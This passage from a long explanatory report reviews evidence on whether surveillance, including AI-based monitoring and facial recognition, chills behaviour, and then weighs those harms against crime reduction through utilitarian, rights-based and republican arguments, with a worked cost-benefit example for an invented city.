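Suppose 1,000 people would have read a website's page about dirty bombs next month, but news of surveillance deters 100 of them. The website records only the 900 visits that happen, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been without the news. If they estimate 1,000 but the true figure is 900, they will find a chilling effect that didn't occur.

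In a November 2013 survey by PEN, a US writers' organisation, 28% of the members who answered said they had censored themselves because of the Snowden revelations. Writers who had censored themselves had more reason to answer, so the figure may be too high. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, quoted in Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), points out that if such statements were taken at face value, anyone could prove they had been chilled just by saying so. Surveys would also miss people who had drifted away from a subject without noticing.

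Surveillance can't chill people who don't know about it. The Snowden studies therefore measure what happened when people learned about surveillance that had been going on for years. In a country where people have long assumed that the state is listening, a new system might not change their behavior, because they are already careful.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Penney took a US government list of terrorism-related keywords and found 48 matching Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, and fitted this model:

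views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × (1 from June 2013, otherwise 0) + *d* × months since June 2013

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly trend before the revelations. A chilling effect should make the sudden change, *c*, negative. If the effect also grows over time, the change in the trend, *d*, should be negative too.

| | All 48 articles | Without the article on Hamas |
|---|---|---|
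| Sudden drop in monthly views | 995,085 (34%) | 693,617 (24%) |
| Trend before June 2013 | Rising | Up 41,421 a month |
| Trend afterwards | No significant change | Down 26,092 a month |

Penney left out the Hamas article because wars in Gaza raised its views from a typical 72,000 a month to more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. That was reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on removing that one article.

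Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% in June 2013. If views of the terrorism articles had fallen at the same rate, every 100 views would have dropped to 85. They dropped to 76, about 11% fewer than expected.

Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on similar subjects that were unlikely to worry anyone. The sensitive articles lost 26% of their views, while articles on infrastructure lost 2%. Articles on domestic security agencies lost 19% in one analysis and 7% in another that allowed for similarity between neighbouring months. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the gap between the security articles and the sensitive ones could be anywhere from 7 to 18 percentage points.

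### Was it the Boston bombing?

When Penney's results became evidence in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent organisation against the NSA, the US Justice Department hired a statistician to examine them. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that the model allows for only one event, the revelations. Bombs had killed people at the Boston Marathon two months earlier. Views of the "jihad" article more than doubled between April and May 2013, and views of "ammonium nitrate", reportedly an ingredient of the bombs, also jumped before falling back.

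A temporary surge like this can produce a false chilling effect. Suppose a set of articles gets 100 views a month for 15 months, 130 in each of April and May 2013 because of the bombing, and 100 a month from June onwards. Nobody has been chilled, but the two high months tilt the trend line for the months before June upwards, so the model predicts 113 views for June. The actual 100 looks like a sudden drop of 12%.

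Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that views of the articles people considered most sensitive did turn downwards in June. The top four were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of the ammonium nitrate article still dropped when he replaced its extreme April figure with the average of March and May. But people are especially likely to look up bombs after a bombing, so fading interest in the Boston bombing would be easiest to mistake for fear of the NSA in these most sensitive articles.

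Salzberg also found that the model shows a significant change of trend if one sets the turning point in April or May. Penney replied that Salzberg had not tested which date fits best. Another problem is that people read less in summer, and six of the 15 months after the revelations were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before.

Some of Salzberg's other objections are weaker. He points out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013. If nothing had changed, about 24 would have done so by chance, so his count shows that readers were more interested in the earlier months. Either a sudden drop in June or a slow decline would produce that pattern. He also complains that only half of the monthly figures fall inside the model's 95% confidence band. If, as is usual, the band shows the uncertainty about the average trend, there is no reason to expect 95% of individual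 months to fall inside it.

Later figures don't support Penney's suggestion that the decline might be permanent. Salzberg found that from July 2015 to November 2018, average views were often as high as in the busiest months before the revelations. Some of the recovery may come from a change in counting, because the later figures include phones and the service Penney used appears to have covered only the desktop site. Readers' interests also changed, so a fixed list of articles is a poor way to measure fear over several years. The article on Islamic State, which was not on the 2011 keyword list, averaged more than 600,000 views a month after July 2015.

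The Wikipedia data are therefore consistent with a chilling effect in the summer of 2013, but the end of a surge in page views after the Boston Marathon bombing would explain them almost as well.

### Google searches in 11 countries

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) used a design that deals with several of these problems. They collected weekly Google data for 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from a government watch list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's own list of popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get them into trouble with the US government, a friend or someone else.

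The researchers then compared searches for each term before and after 6 June, and searches for sensitive terms with those for harmless ones in the same week. A general summer fall in searching would affect both kinds of term and so cancel out. Google reports searches on an index from 0 to 100, which averaged 13 across the sample.

| Change in the index relative to less sensitive terms | United States | Ten other countries |
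|---|---|---|
| Terms that might cause trouble with the US government | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Terms that might cause trouble with a friend | No significant change | −0.5 |

These changes are hard to turn into a percentage. Across all 11 countries, the index for government-sensitive terms fell by 2.1 points relative to harmless terms, which is about 16% of the average index. Part of that gap comes from a slight rise in searches for the harmless terms. Marthews and Tucker put the drop at roughly 10%, and Penney cites their working paper for a figure of 5%. Google doesn't publish the number of searches behind its index, so nobody outside the company can say how many fewer searches people made.

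The result held up in several tests. Marthews and Tucker ran the same analysis on 2012, as if the revelations had come that June, and found no drop, so summer is an unlikely explanation. They still found a drop when they used only the five weeks before and after 6 June, and in the United States it was about the same size. That window starts more than two weeks after the Boston bombing, so it excludes the peak of interest but not all of the decline that followed. Controlling for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA made no difference. They did not control for news about terrorism, but their list also includes subjects unrelated to terrorism.

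Some people may have moved their searches elsewhere instead of giving them up. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew after the revelations but had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. Switching to DuckDuckGo could explain much of the drop only if the people who switched had been making a very large share of the sensitive searches.

StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the effect "small but definite" and said a Twitter claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words was wildly exaggerated. It was describing an earlier draft of the study, which found the effect only in the United States. The later version also found it abroad, so the American result, which appears in both, is more dependable. That result withstands the objections better than the Wikipedia result, but it is evidence only about the rest of 2013.

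Research on other kinds of exposure has found little or no effect. Penney describes an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of having embarrassing behaviour published online did not make people behave more conventionally. Similarly, in the American search data, people did not cut back on searches that might embarrass them in front of a friend. Who might see them, and what that person could do, may matter more to people than being seen.

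### Keeping minority opinions quiet

Unlike reading about a subject, posting an opinion also exposes people to their friends and neighbours. According to the spiral of silence, a theory from the 1970s, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem even rarer and silences others who share it.

In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) tested whether government monitoring makes this worse. She showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq, reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet, and asked how willing they would be to give their opinion. She also asked what they thought most Americans believed and whether they considered the monitoring justified.

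The reaction depended on what people thought of surveillance. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, people who supported surveillance spoke up when they felt they were in the majority and held back when they felt they were not. Those who tolerated it did the same to a lesser extent. These two groups made up most of the participants. Opponents did not follow the pattern.

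If this is right, polls showing that people accept surveillance are poor evidence that it does no harm. Someone may approve of monitoring and still keep an unpopular opinion to themselves because of it, perhaps without feeling they have given anything up.

But the finding needs a larger test. If the participants were spread evenly across three attitudes to surveillance, and half of each group were reminded of it, each of the six resulting groups would have only about 42 people. A few unusual answers could create or hide a difference. The participants were also only saying what they would do about an imaginary post, and people could behave differently when they might annoy their friends or want to win a real argument. An experiment on a working discussion site, with real comments and randomly assigned notices about monitoring, would be much more convincing.

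### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police in China buy more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison of places could make the software appear to cause protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using weather data.

They combined 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of government contracts, including 28,023 between facial recognition companies and police or other security bodies. They also worked out which weather conditions usually go with more unrest in China. Local officials don't control the weather, so changes in it work like a series of small natural experiments. Suppose such weather normally adds two episodes of unrest in a city with little facial recognition, but only one in a city that has bought a lot. The software may then have prevented one episode in the second city.

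Beraja and colleagues found that weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect on unrest where security agencies had built up more facial recognition by the previous quarter. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect some cities being richer or more modern. Places with a history of unrest did not react differently to the weather either.

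The study is good evidence that police use of the technology reduces unrest, but much weaker evidence of a chilling effect. The data would look the same whether people stayed at home because they feared that a camera would identify them, or police used the system to find organisers beforehand or to reach a crowd before it grew.

Police changed in other ways at the same time. Places with unrest bought more high-resolution cameras, and agencies with more facial recognition then hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the cameras and these staffing changes. This also strengthens the objection to Liang and colleagues' use of past protests to isolate the effect of cameras.

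The measure of unrest comes from news reports, and only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone. But if police with facial recognition break up a gathering before a reporter hears about it, the data will undercount unrest.

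### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Interviews can show what people gave up and why, which web traffic and protest counts can't. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists, who had reason to think the state was watching them. Interviewees described being careful about what they said and whom they met. People who were not targets themselves also grew afraid of contact with anyone the state might be following.

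This matters because most of the other studies measure each person's behavior separately. If journalists keep working but their sources stop answering the phone, a survey of the journalists might find no self-censorship.

Both governments have also arrested and beaten opponents, so a Ugandan activist who avoids a meeting may fear prison much more than being watched. This makes the effect of surveillance hard to separate from the effect of repression, as it was with the cameras in Xinjiang and the drones over Waziristan, where people stopped gathering because gatherings had been bombed. The interviewees' work also made them likely targets, so their experience is weak evidence of how a shopkeeper in Kampala reacts to a new street camera.

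Studies of AI-based surveillance from 2025 and 2026 have also relied mostly on self-reports. Egyptians who knew more about the state's systems reported more self-censorship, people in south Lebanon said they changed the subject when a drone appeared, and students facing emotion detection said they thought about how they looked instead of the lesson. These accounts suggest that AI surveillance can make people cautious about how they move and what their faces show, as well as what they write. But none of these studies compared behaviour before and after the surveillance began.

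Employers could run such a study fairly easily. A company planning to have a language model scan its internal messages could announce the change to randomly chosen offices first, then count how often people in each office raise complaints or mention the union. To avoid adding to the harm, the researchers would need to keep only the totals and never reveal who wrote what.

### Do people get used to being watched?

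In *Long-term effects of ubiquitous surveillance in the home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put video cameras and microphones into ten volunteer households in Helsinki and logged the use of computers, phones, televisions and loyalty cards. They followed the 12 residents for six months.

People reported annoyance, anxiety and sometimes anger. Most gradually got used to the system, even when they disliked it, and standard measures of mental health did not clearly worsen. One household left after six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable.

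The participants had also changed what they did at home, for example by hiding from the cameras to undress or going elsewhere for private conversations. They were calm partly because they had worked out where and when they could be private.

"Getting used to it" can therefore mean at least three things, and a question about stress can't tell them apart.

| | Would they prefer no surveillance? | Has their behaviour changed? | What should happen if it ends? |
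|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | They don't mind either way | No | Very little |
| Resignation | Yes, but they think objecting is pointless | Not necessarily | Relief |
| Rearranged routines | Perhaps | Yes | Old habits return |

Resignation seems to be common. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) surveyed about 1,500 Americans on the data that companies collect. Of those surveyed, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but accepted that they had little. The people in Manchester who told Boucher that CCTV had already taken their privacy may have felt similarly resigned. If people don't expect complaining to work, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that they are comfortable with surveillance.

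The Helsinki households probably had an easier time than most people under surveillance. They had volunteered, they knew researchers were collecting the data, and they could leave. People who hate being recorded would not have signed up. With ten households and no comparison group, the study can show that adaptation is possible, but not how common it is.

Whether people adapt to surveillance may depend on what the watcher can do to them. In Yemen, people reacted to drone strikes about as strongly late in the campaign as at the start. People have reason to relax around a camera if nothing ever comes of it, but not around a drone that can kill them. Whether workers adapt to monitoring could depend on whether their scores lead to warnings.

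Researchers could learn a lot by studying what happens when surveillance stops. If a warehouse switches off its idle-time alerts and workers start taking breaks again, the alerts had changed how they worked, whatever they said in a survey. A study that covered only the first months after installation would miss this.

### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on effects that last for decades concerns the Stasi, the East German secret police. By 1989 it had about 189,000 informers, roughly one for every 90 people. They reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines whether areas with more informers were still worse off after Germany reunified in 1990.

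Comparing areas directly would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or rebellious. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each East German district had its own Stasi office, which oversaw the smaller county offices, and some districts relied on informers more heavily than others. Neighbouring counties in different districts could therefore have similar people and economies but different numbers of informers.

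The researchers compared counties along these borders. They also used an instrumental variable, as Liang and colleagues did for protests and cameras, to isolate the part of the difference in informers that came from district policy rather than county conditions. The districts disappeared after reunification, so current differences in local government are less likely to explain the results.

People from areas with more Stasi informers trusted other people and institutions less, and took less part in politics. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. These differences persisted long after the Stasi was gone.

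The main weakness is that the districts may have differed in more than their use of informers. If a district with many informers also had harsher party leaders or worse-run factories, the estimated effect of spying would include some of the damage they caused. Still, comparing neighbouring counties gives much stronger evidence than comparing all of East Germany with the West, because the two countries differed in almost everything.

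East German surveillance used human informers, and the damage it did to trust between people may not carry over to machines. East Germans had reason to be careful with a colleague, who might be an informer. After 1990, many people could read their files and find out that a friend had been one. A street camera gives nobody a reason to suspect a friend. Automated surveillance can still damage trust when it relies on human tips, as in Waziristan, where people believed that neighbours were planting chips to guide drones.

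The economic results may not apply to automated surveillance either. The Stasi could block a promotion or a university place, and someone who had learned to avoid attention might never start a business. A camera network that only looks for wanted criminals has no such power over careers, though software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan could.

Automated surveillance could be worse than the Stasi's in its reach. The Stasi kept files on roughly a third of the population and needed a person to write each report. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, note that digital surveillance is much more pervasive than physical surveillance. The lower political participation in East Germany may be the result most likely to recur, because a person who avoids politics to keep a clean record has the same reason to do so whether a neighbour or a computer keeps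 it.

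## How should these harms be weighed against the benefits of monitoring?

A city deciding whether to install cameras has to compare benefits and harms that have no common unit, such as a prevented burglary and a political meeting that someone decides to skip. One approach converts everything into changes in people's wellbeing and adds them up. Some critics of this approach argue that freedom from constant watching is a right, and others that the main problem is the power cameras give to whoever runs them. Ordinary cameras seem to reduce crime modestly, but once the harms are assigned a value, the decision can depend on a fall in life satisfaction far too small for any survey to detect.

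### What cameras do to crime

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, relative to places without them. Crime fell most, and most consistently, in car parks, and it also fell in residential areas. The review found no clear effect on violent crime. Cameras worked better where staff actively watched the screens, which suggests that software able to watch every screen might increase the benefit. They also worked better alongside other measures, such as lighting or patrols, which may account for some of the reduction.

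Evidence assessors disagree about this review. McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention* gives it four stars out of five, while 3ie, an organisation that assesses research for policymakers, rates its confidence in the review as low. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) relies mainly on the same review, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings.

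The 13% reduction also applies only to the places the cameras cover. If those places have a tenth of a city's crime, the city's total falls by 1.3%, and by less if some offenders commit their crimes a few streets away instead.

Facial recognition may have larger benefits. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) uses data from 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 to compare changes in crime after police adopted the software with changes over the same years elsewhere. Homicide and other serious violence fell, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crime did not grow. The falls were larger in cities that adopted early, perhaps because the benefit builds up over time or because those cities had better police forces to begin with. American police in those years mostly searched stored pictures, so the study provides little evidence about scanning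 crowds.

There is much less evidence on live scanning. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21%. But the force gave no figures for a comparison area. If crime fell by 8% in similar town centres without the cameras, the cameras would account for only about 2.5 points of the drop. Police also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime often falls without any intervention. When Statewatch asked for more details, the force said they would appear in its annual report.

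University of Cambridge researchers tested whether live facial recognition affected crime in Essex, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says the researchers found no noticeable effect. Computer Weekly reports that researchers who evaluated earlier trials in South Wales could not estimate how much crime, if any, the technology prevented.

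Arrests can still make a monitoring system worth having, even if it deters nobody. The people police caught in Croydon included a man wanted for rape, and 37 of the arrests were for breaking court conditions, some of which are meant to protect a particular victim.

### Counting lost welfare

Jeremy Bentham, who designed the panopticon, also founded utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. On this view, a sleepless night caused by a camera counts as much as an equally bad one caused by a burglar.

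The legal scholar Bambauer argues that police facial recognition poses real risks to privacy and racial fairness, but that objections based on those risks probably fail a "Compared to what?" test. The alternative to an unreliable camera may be an unreliable eyewitness or an officer acting on a hunch. This argument is strong against critics who expect the software to be perfect, but weaker when the alternative is not to scan a crowd at all.

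British officials already have a way to put a monetary value on changes in wellbeing. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses survey ratings of life satisfaction from 0 to 10. It values a one-point change in one person's score lasting one year at £13,000 (range £10,000 to £16,000) in 2019 prices. A policy that lowered 500 people's scores by 0.2 points for two years would therefore cost 500 × 0.2 × 2 × £13,000 = £2.6 million. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) shows that the Chancellor was still citing the guidance in June 2026.

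This approach includes distress in decisions that often leave it out. Kiley Seymour, who led the experiment on cameras and face perception, said in The Debrief's *This is Your Brain On Surveillance* that public debate mostly weighs privacy against security and should also consider mental health. Writing about drones for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the researchers who studied phone records in Yemen similarly argue that military planners count the dead but omit the people who flee.

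Weighing harms only by how people feel can favour secrecy. If a city's residents would be upset to learn about a camera network, hiding it produces more wellbeing than announcing it. A utilitarian can answer that secrets come out and destroy trust. That is often true, but it makes the objection to secret surveillance depend on the chance of discovery.

### A right that others' gains can't buy out

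The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a small benefit to most people is not enough to justify overriding someone's right. Police can't search every house in a street for a stolen bicycle, even if the owner's relief would outweigh the neighbours' annoyance. Someone who sees freedom from constant surveillance as this kind of right can still accept a camera search for a kidnapped child, but would not accept permanent tracking of everyone to make parking slightly safer.

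Crime victims also have rights, which cameras may protect. Defenders of a right not to be watched usually answer that a government is more responsible for what it does to people than for crimes it fails to prevent. Most people would accept that argument against a camera in a bedroom, but it is less convincing against a camera on a street with repeated stabbings.

It is also hard to say how much monitoring violates the right. A police officer's glance doesn't, but a complete record of someone's movements for a year probably does. The Croydon cameras ran only occasionally and kept little data, while the warehouse scanners recorded whole shifts. The scanners seem more intrusive, although far fewer people publicly object to them.

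### Power without checks

The third position comes from republicanism, a tradition that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. It defines a free person as someone who does not live at another's mercy. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Pettit (2026) starts from a single choice, which he describes as a set of options that a person can take or leave as they wish. A packer, for example, can attend a union meeting, join by phone or stay at home. If her manager can find out what she chose and punish her for it as he pleases, he dominates her in that choice, even if he never punishes anyone. In the standard example, a slave is not free even if a kind master lets him do as he likes all day.

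Pettit named this idea "freedom as non-domination" in 1997. *How to be free when the state is watching* (Horňanová, 2025) compares it with liberal accounts of freedom and concludes that it better explains the danger of mass surveillance. Liberals mainly object to interference, while republicans, who hold the non-domination view, can object as soon as a state is able to watch everyone, even before it does so.

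Critics of the republican view of freedom reply that if the mere power to interfere makes people unfree, almost everyone is unfree, since any neighbour with a kitchen knife could interfere with their choices. These critics focus on how likely interference is, so they see little loss of freedom if the chance that officials will misuse a camera network is one in a million. The view's defenders answer that power is acceptable when the people under it can control it through courts, elections and effective penalties. A neighbour who attacks someone goes to prison, but an official who looks up an ex-wife's movements may go unpunished if nobody checks the logs.

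Republican theorists of freedom can accept cameras. If an order bars a woman's violent former partner from her street but nobody enforces it, she lives at his mercy, and a camera that catches him there makes her freer. But these theorists demand that someone independent decide who may search the footage and find out when those people break the rules.

### Someone who never finds out

The positions differ most over people who never learn of the surveillance. Suppose British police search the passport database for a burglar, and the software compares his picture with one of a nurse in Leeds. It finds no match, and she never hears about it.

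| | Has she lost anything? | What would fix the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost welfare | Nothing she can feel, though she ran a small risk of a false match | More accurate software and careful checks |
| A right | Yes, because police used a travel document for a purpose she had not agreed to | Searching only for reasons serious enough to justify it |
| Unchecked power | Yes, if officers could search whenever they liked, and even if they never did | Outside approval, records of every search and penalties for misuse |

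The risk in the first row can be serious. Wilding and Booth report that police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with someone else of South Asian heritage. Some utilitarians would also say the nurse is worse off if she wanted police to leave her picture alone, since a wish can be frustrated without the person knowing. However, no survey of life satisfaction could detect this harm.

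The philosopher Stanley Benn gave a good reason for the right in 1971. He argued that watching people in secret gives them a false picture of their situation, so they can't decide how to act based on the facts. This reason applies well to a man whom detectives film for a month, but it is less clear what the nurse would have decided differently.

The republican answer seems the most useful because it explains why a search that a judge approved differs from one that an officer did out of curiosity, even though the nurse feels nothing in either case. It also gives a city a way to act on that difference. But it doesn't provide a way to decide how many cameras are worth having once the checks are in place.

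### Tiny losses, grave losses and minorities

The Treasury's method gives equal changes equal weight, whoever experiences them, so a fall of 0.001 points for each of a million people counts the same as a fall of one point for each of 1,000 people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known reason to doubt this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is suffering painful electric shocks, but rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought it right to rescue him however many people were watching.

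Both sides of the camera debate can use this argument, because anyone who refuses to add up small losses should also refuse to add up small gains. Supporters can say that slight unease among a million residents doesn't outweigh the harm to one stabbing victim. Opponents can say that a slight feeling of safety among a million residents doesn't outweigh the harm to the man arrested for a crime committed 100 miles away.

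Adding up harms and benefits also hides who is harmed. In the Cambridge test in Essex, four of the six people whom the software misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If everyone had faced the same risk, that would happen about one time in 27. The numbers are small, but the disparity is in the same direction as in London's false alerts.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging proposals, tells officials to look at effects on different groups and lets them give extra weight to money that goes to poorer people. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. For a group whose median income is 20% below the national figure, the weight is (1 / 0.8)^1.3, or about 1.34, so £1 counts as £1.34. Because this weight depends only on income, it makes no adjustment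 for people with average incomes whom police scan every day.

The minority may also gain more than others from monitoring. Bambauer notes that Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white Americans to be victims of crime. A Black shopkeeper in a dangerous area might be among those most harmed by false alerts and most helped by the protection. An assessor has to work out both effects for the same people, rather than assume that one group benefits while another bears the burden.

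### Adaptation, false fears and consent

The Treasury guidance tells analysts to allow for people adjusting to change. If cameras lower someone's life satisfaction by 0.1 points for ten years, the total loss is one point-year. If the person adjusts, so that half of the remaining effect disappears each year, the total is only about 0.2 point-years.

Distress scores can recover for different reasons. The people in the Helsinki homes calmed down partly because they had found ways around the cameras. If their recovery counted as the end of the harm, surveillance would seem less harmful the more people rearranged their lives to avoid it. It makes more sense to stop counting distress when it fades but keep counting whatever people have given up.

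Fears based on mistakes are harder to weigh. The tracking chips that people feared in Waziristan may never have existed, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative article notes that Pakistanis' beliefs about drones shape their attitudes even when militant propaganda has misinformed them. A mistaken fear is just as unpleasant as an accurate one, but the best remedy may be an honest explanation rather than the removal of the aircraft. A reasonable rule is to count the fear that would remain after the operator had told people the truth in a way they could check. An operator that insists on secrecy should also be held responsible for fears based on rumours. The same rule applies to comfort, so a city that dismisses mistaken fears shouldn't count it as a benefit when residents feel safer because of cameras that don't work.

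Consent does little to justify a system that covers everyone. A shopper can in theory avoid Croydon High Street, but someone who lives above a shop there can't. A packer can refuse to carry the scanner only by finding another job. Most people support police facial recognition, but their support doesn't mean that the rest have consented. This hardly matters to a utilitarian, who treats consent only as a sign of what people want. Someone who believes in a right not to be watched can't accept that a majority has waived it for everyone else. Republican theorists would put less weight on individual consent than on whether residents can challenge the system and vote to end it.

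### A worked example: the invented city of Eastmere

Eastmere is an invented city of one million people that is considering a dense network of AI cameras. Only the prices in the example are real. Assume that the network costs £5 million a year and prevents 4,000 crimes a year: 1,000 assaults that cause injury, 300 robberies, 1,000 home burglaries and 1,700 thefts from vehicles. Also assume that being watched lowers life satisfaction by 0.001 points for 950,000 residents and by 0.01 points for the other 50,000, who belong to a minority that police watch heavily. A fall of 0.001 points is like being one point less satisfied for nine hours a year. In the guidance's example, sewage flooding inside a home lowers life satisfaction by about half a point.

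The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) estimates the cost of each type of crime, including the victim's suffering, lost work and police time. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, advise leaving out spending on things like burglar alarms when a policy reduces crime only slightly, because people will keep buying them. Without that spending and the cost of running insurance, an assault with injury costs £15,590, a robbery £10,370, a burglary £6,680 and a theft from a vehicle £1,290.

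| | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes prevented | 1,000 × £15,590 + 300 × £10,370 + 1,000 × £6,680 + 1,700 × £1,290 | +£27.6 million |
| Running the network | Assumed | −£5.0 million |
| Loss to most residents | 950,000 × 0.001 × £13,000 | −£12.4 million |
| Loss to the heavily watched minority | 50,000 × 0.01 × £13,000 | −£6.5 million |
| **Net benefit** | | **+£3.7 million** |

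Eastmere should apparently install the cameras. The *Green Book* tells officials to calculate switching values, which measure how far an assumption has to change before a proposal stops being worthwhile.

| Assumption | Starting value | The verdict reverses at about |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in life satisfaction for most residents | 0.001 points | 0.0013 points |
| Fall for the heavily watched minority | 0.01 points | 0.016 points |
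| Assaults prevented | 1,000 | 760 |
| Value of one point for one year | £13,000 | £15,600 |

The last of these is within the Treasury's range, so an official who used the top value of £16,000 would reject the cameras. The number of assaults prevented is even less certain. Piza and colleagues found no clear effect on violence, and if the cameras prevented no assaults, Eastmere would lose £11.9 million a year.

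The effect on most residents is the hardest to measure. If their scores typically differ from the average by about two points, a study would need about 63 million people with cameras and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.001. A survey of 10,000 people, half of them under cameras, could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.11 or more. Across Eastmere, a fall of 0.11 would be a loss worth about £1.5 billion a year, more than 50 times the value of the crimes prevented, so a survey that found no effect would not settle whether the harms outweigh the benefits. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If most residents felt slightly safer, as locals in Chinese cities seem to, and their scores rose by 0.001 points, the net benefit would rise to £28.4 million.

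The Treasury guidance warns that life satisfaction surveys are unlikely to detect very small or improbable effects. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows how little unease would cancel the benefit, although it can't show whether that unease exists.

The total also doesn't show how the gains and losses are divided between the majority and the minority. If everyone benefits equally from the fall in crime and shares the running costs, each member of the majority gains about £10 a year and each member of the minority loses about £107. To break even, the minority would have to receive about a quarter of the benefit from reduced crime, five times its share of the population. That could happen if the cameras prevented crime mainly in the minority's neighbourhoods.

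The prices assigned to crimes also leave out the fear felt by victims' families, and counting it would favour the cameras. Other omissions favour the cameras already, because the calculation leaves out wrongful arrests, abandoned protests and the chance that a future government will use the network against its opponents. It also compares the cameras only with doing nothing, although Eastmere might prevent more crime by spending the £5 million on street lighting. Finally, it gives no value to rights or to freedom from unchecked power.

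The *Green Book* suggests handling benefits that have no price by asking how much they would have to be worth to change the result, and the same test works for costs. In Eastmere the threshold is £3.72 per resident per year. A councillor who thinks that walking through the city unrecorded is worth more than that to the average resident should vote against monitoring. Someone who regards it as a right would reject the test itself, because it treats the right as something that can be sold.

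### What to measure before and after

Police have rarely collected the evidence needed to weigh these harms against the benefits. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li studied trials of live facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. The London trials focused on finding wanted people and did not assess harm, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*. The trials also did not produce clear evidence of benefits.

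A better assessment would start at least a year before the cameras are installed and include similar districts that won't get them or will get them later.

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Victim surveys and police records | The same, including nearby streets to which crime may have moved |
| Distress | Sleep, anxiety and life satisfaction, with extra interviews in heavily watched groups | The same people every few months for several years |
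| Behaviour | Attendance at meetings, places of worship and clinics near the planned cameras | The same counts, repeated if the cameras are ever switched off |
| Errors | Hand counts of who walks past, by ethnic group | False alerts, stops and how long they last, by ethnic group |
| Power | Who may search, for what reasons and with whose approval | Outside checks of the search records, and what happened to anyone who misused them |

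Police records can't replace the victim surveys. If only one robbery in four is reported to the police, a fall of 75 recorded robberies means about 300 fewer took place. Cameras can also reveal crimes that nobody would have reported, so the recorded number may rise while the true number falls.

Questions about sleep or anxiety are more likely to detect a modest effect than questions about life satisfaction, but they would also miss an effect as small as the one in Eastmere. Of the items in the table, only checks on search records can protect someone like the nurse in Leeds, because she has nothing to report.

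The city should also write down in advance which results would make it remove the cameras. Eastmere might remove them if the number of assaults prevented falls below 760, if attendance at mosques near the cameras drops by a tenth more than elsewhere, or if an outside auditor finds improper searches that nobody punished. Without such a list, officials who have already paid for a network can easily find a reason to keep it.

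## Do laws and official assessments count these harms?

Hardly any law would require a city like Eastmere to find out how its cameras make people feel or what people stop doing because of them. US federal courts don't let people sue over fear of surveillance alone. European judges give weight to chilling effects, usually without measuring them, and EU law bans a few kinds of monitoring outright.

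### Fear as an injury in American courts

After riots in Detroit in 1967, the US Army began collecting information on public events that might turn violent. Most of it came from newspapers, but agents also attended open meetings and noted who spoke. A group of activists sued, arguing that the mere existence of the system discouraged people from using their First Amendment rights to free speech and assembly.

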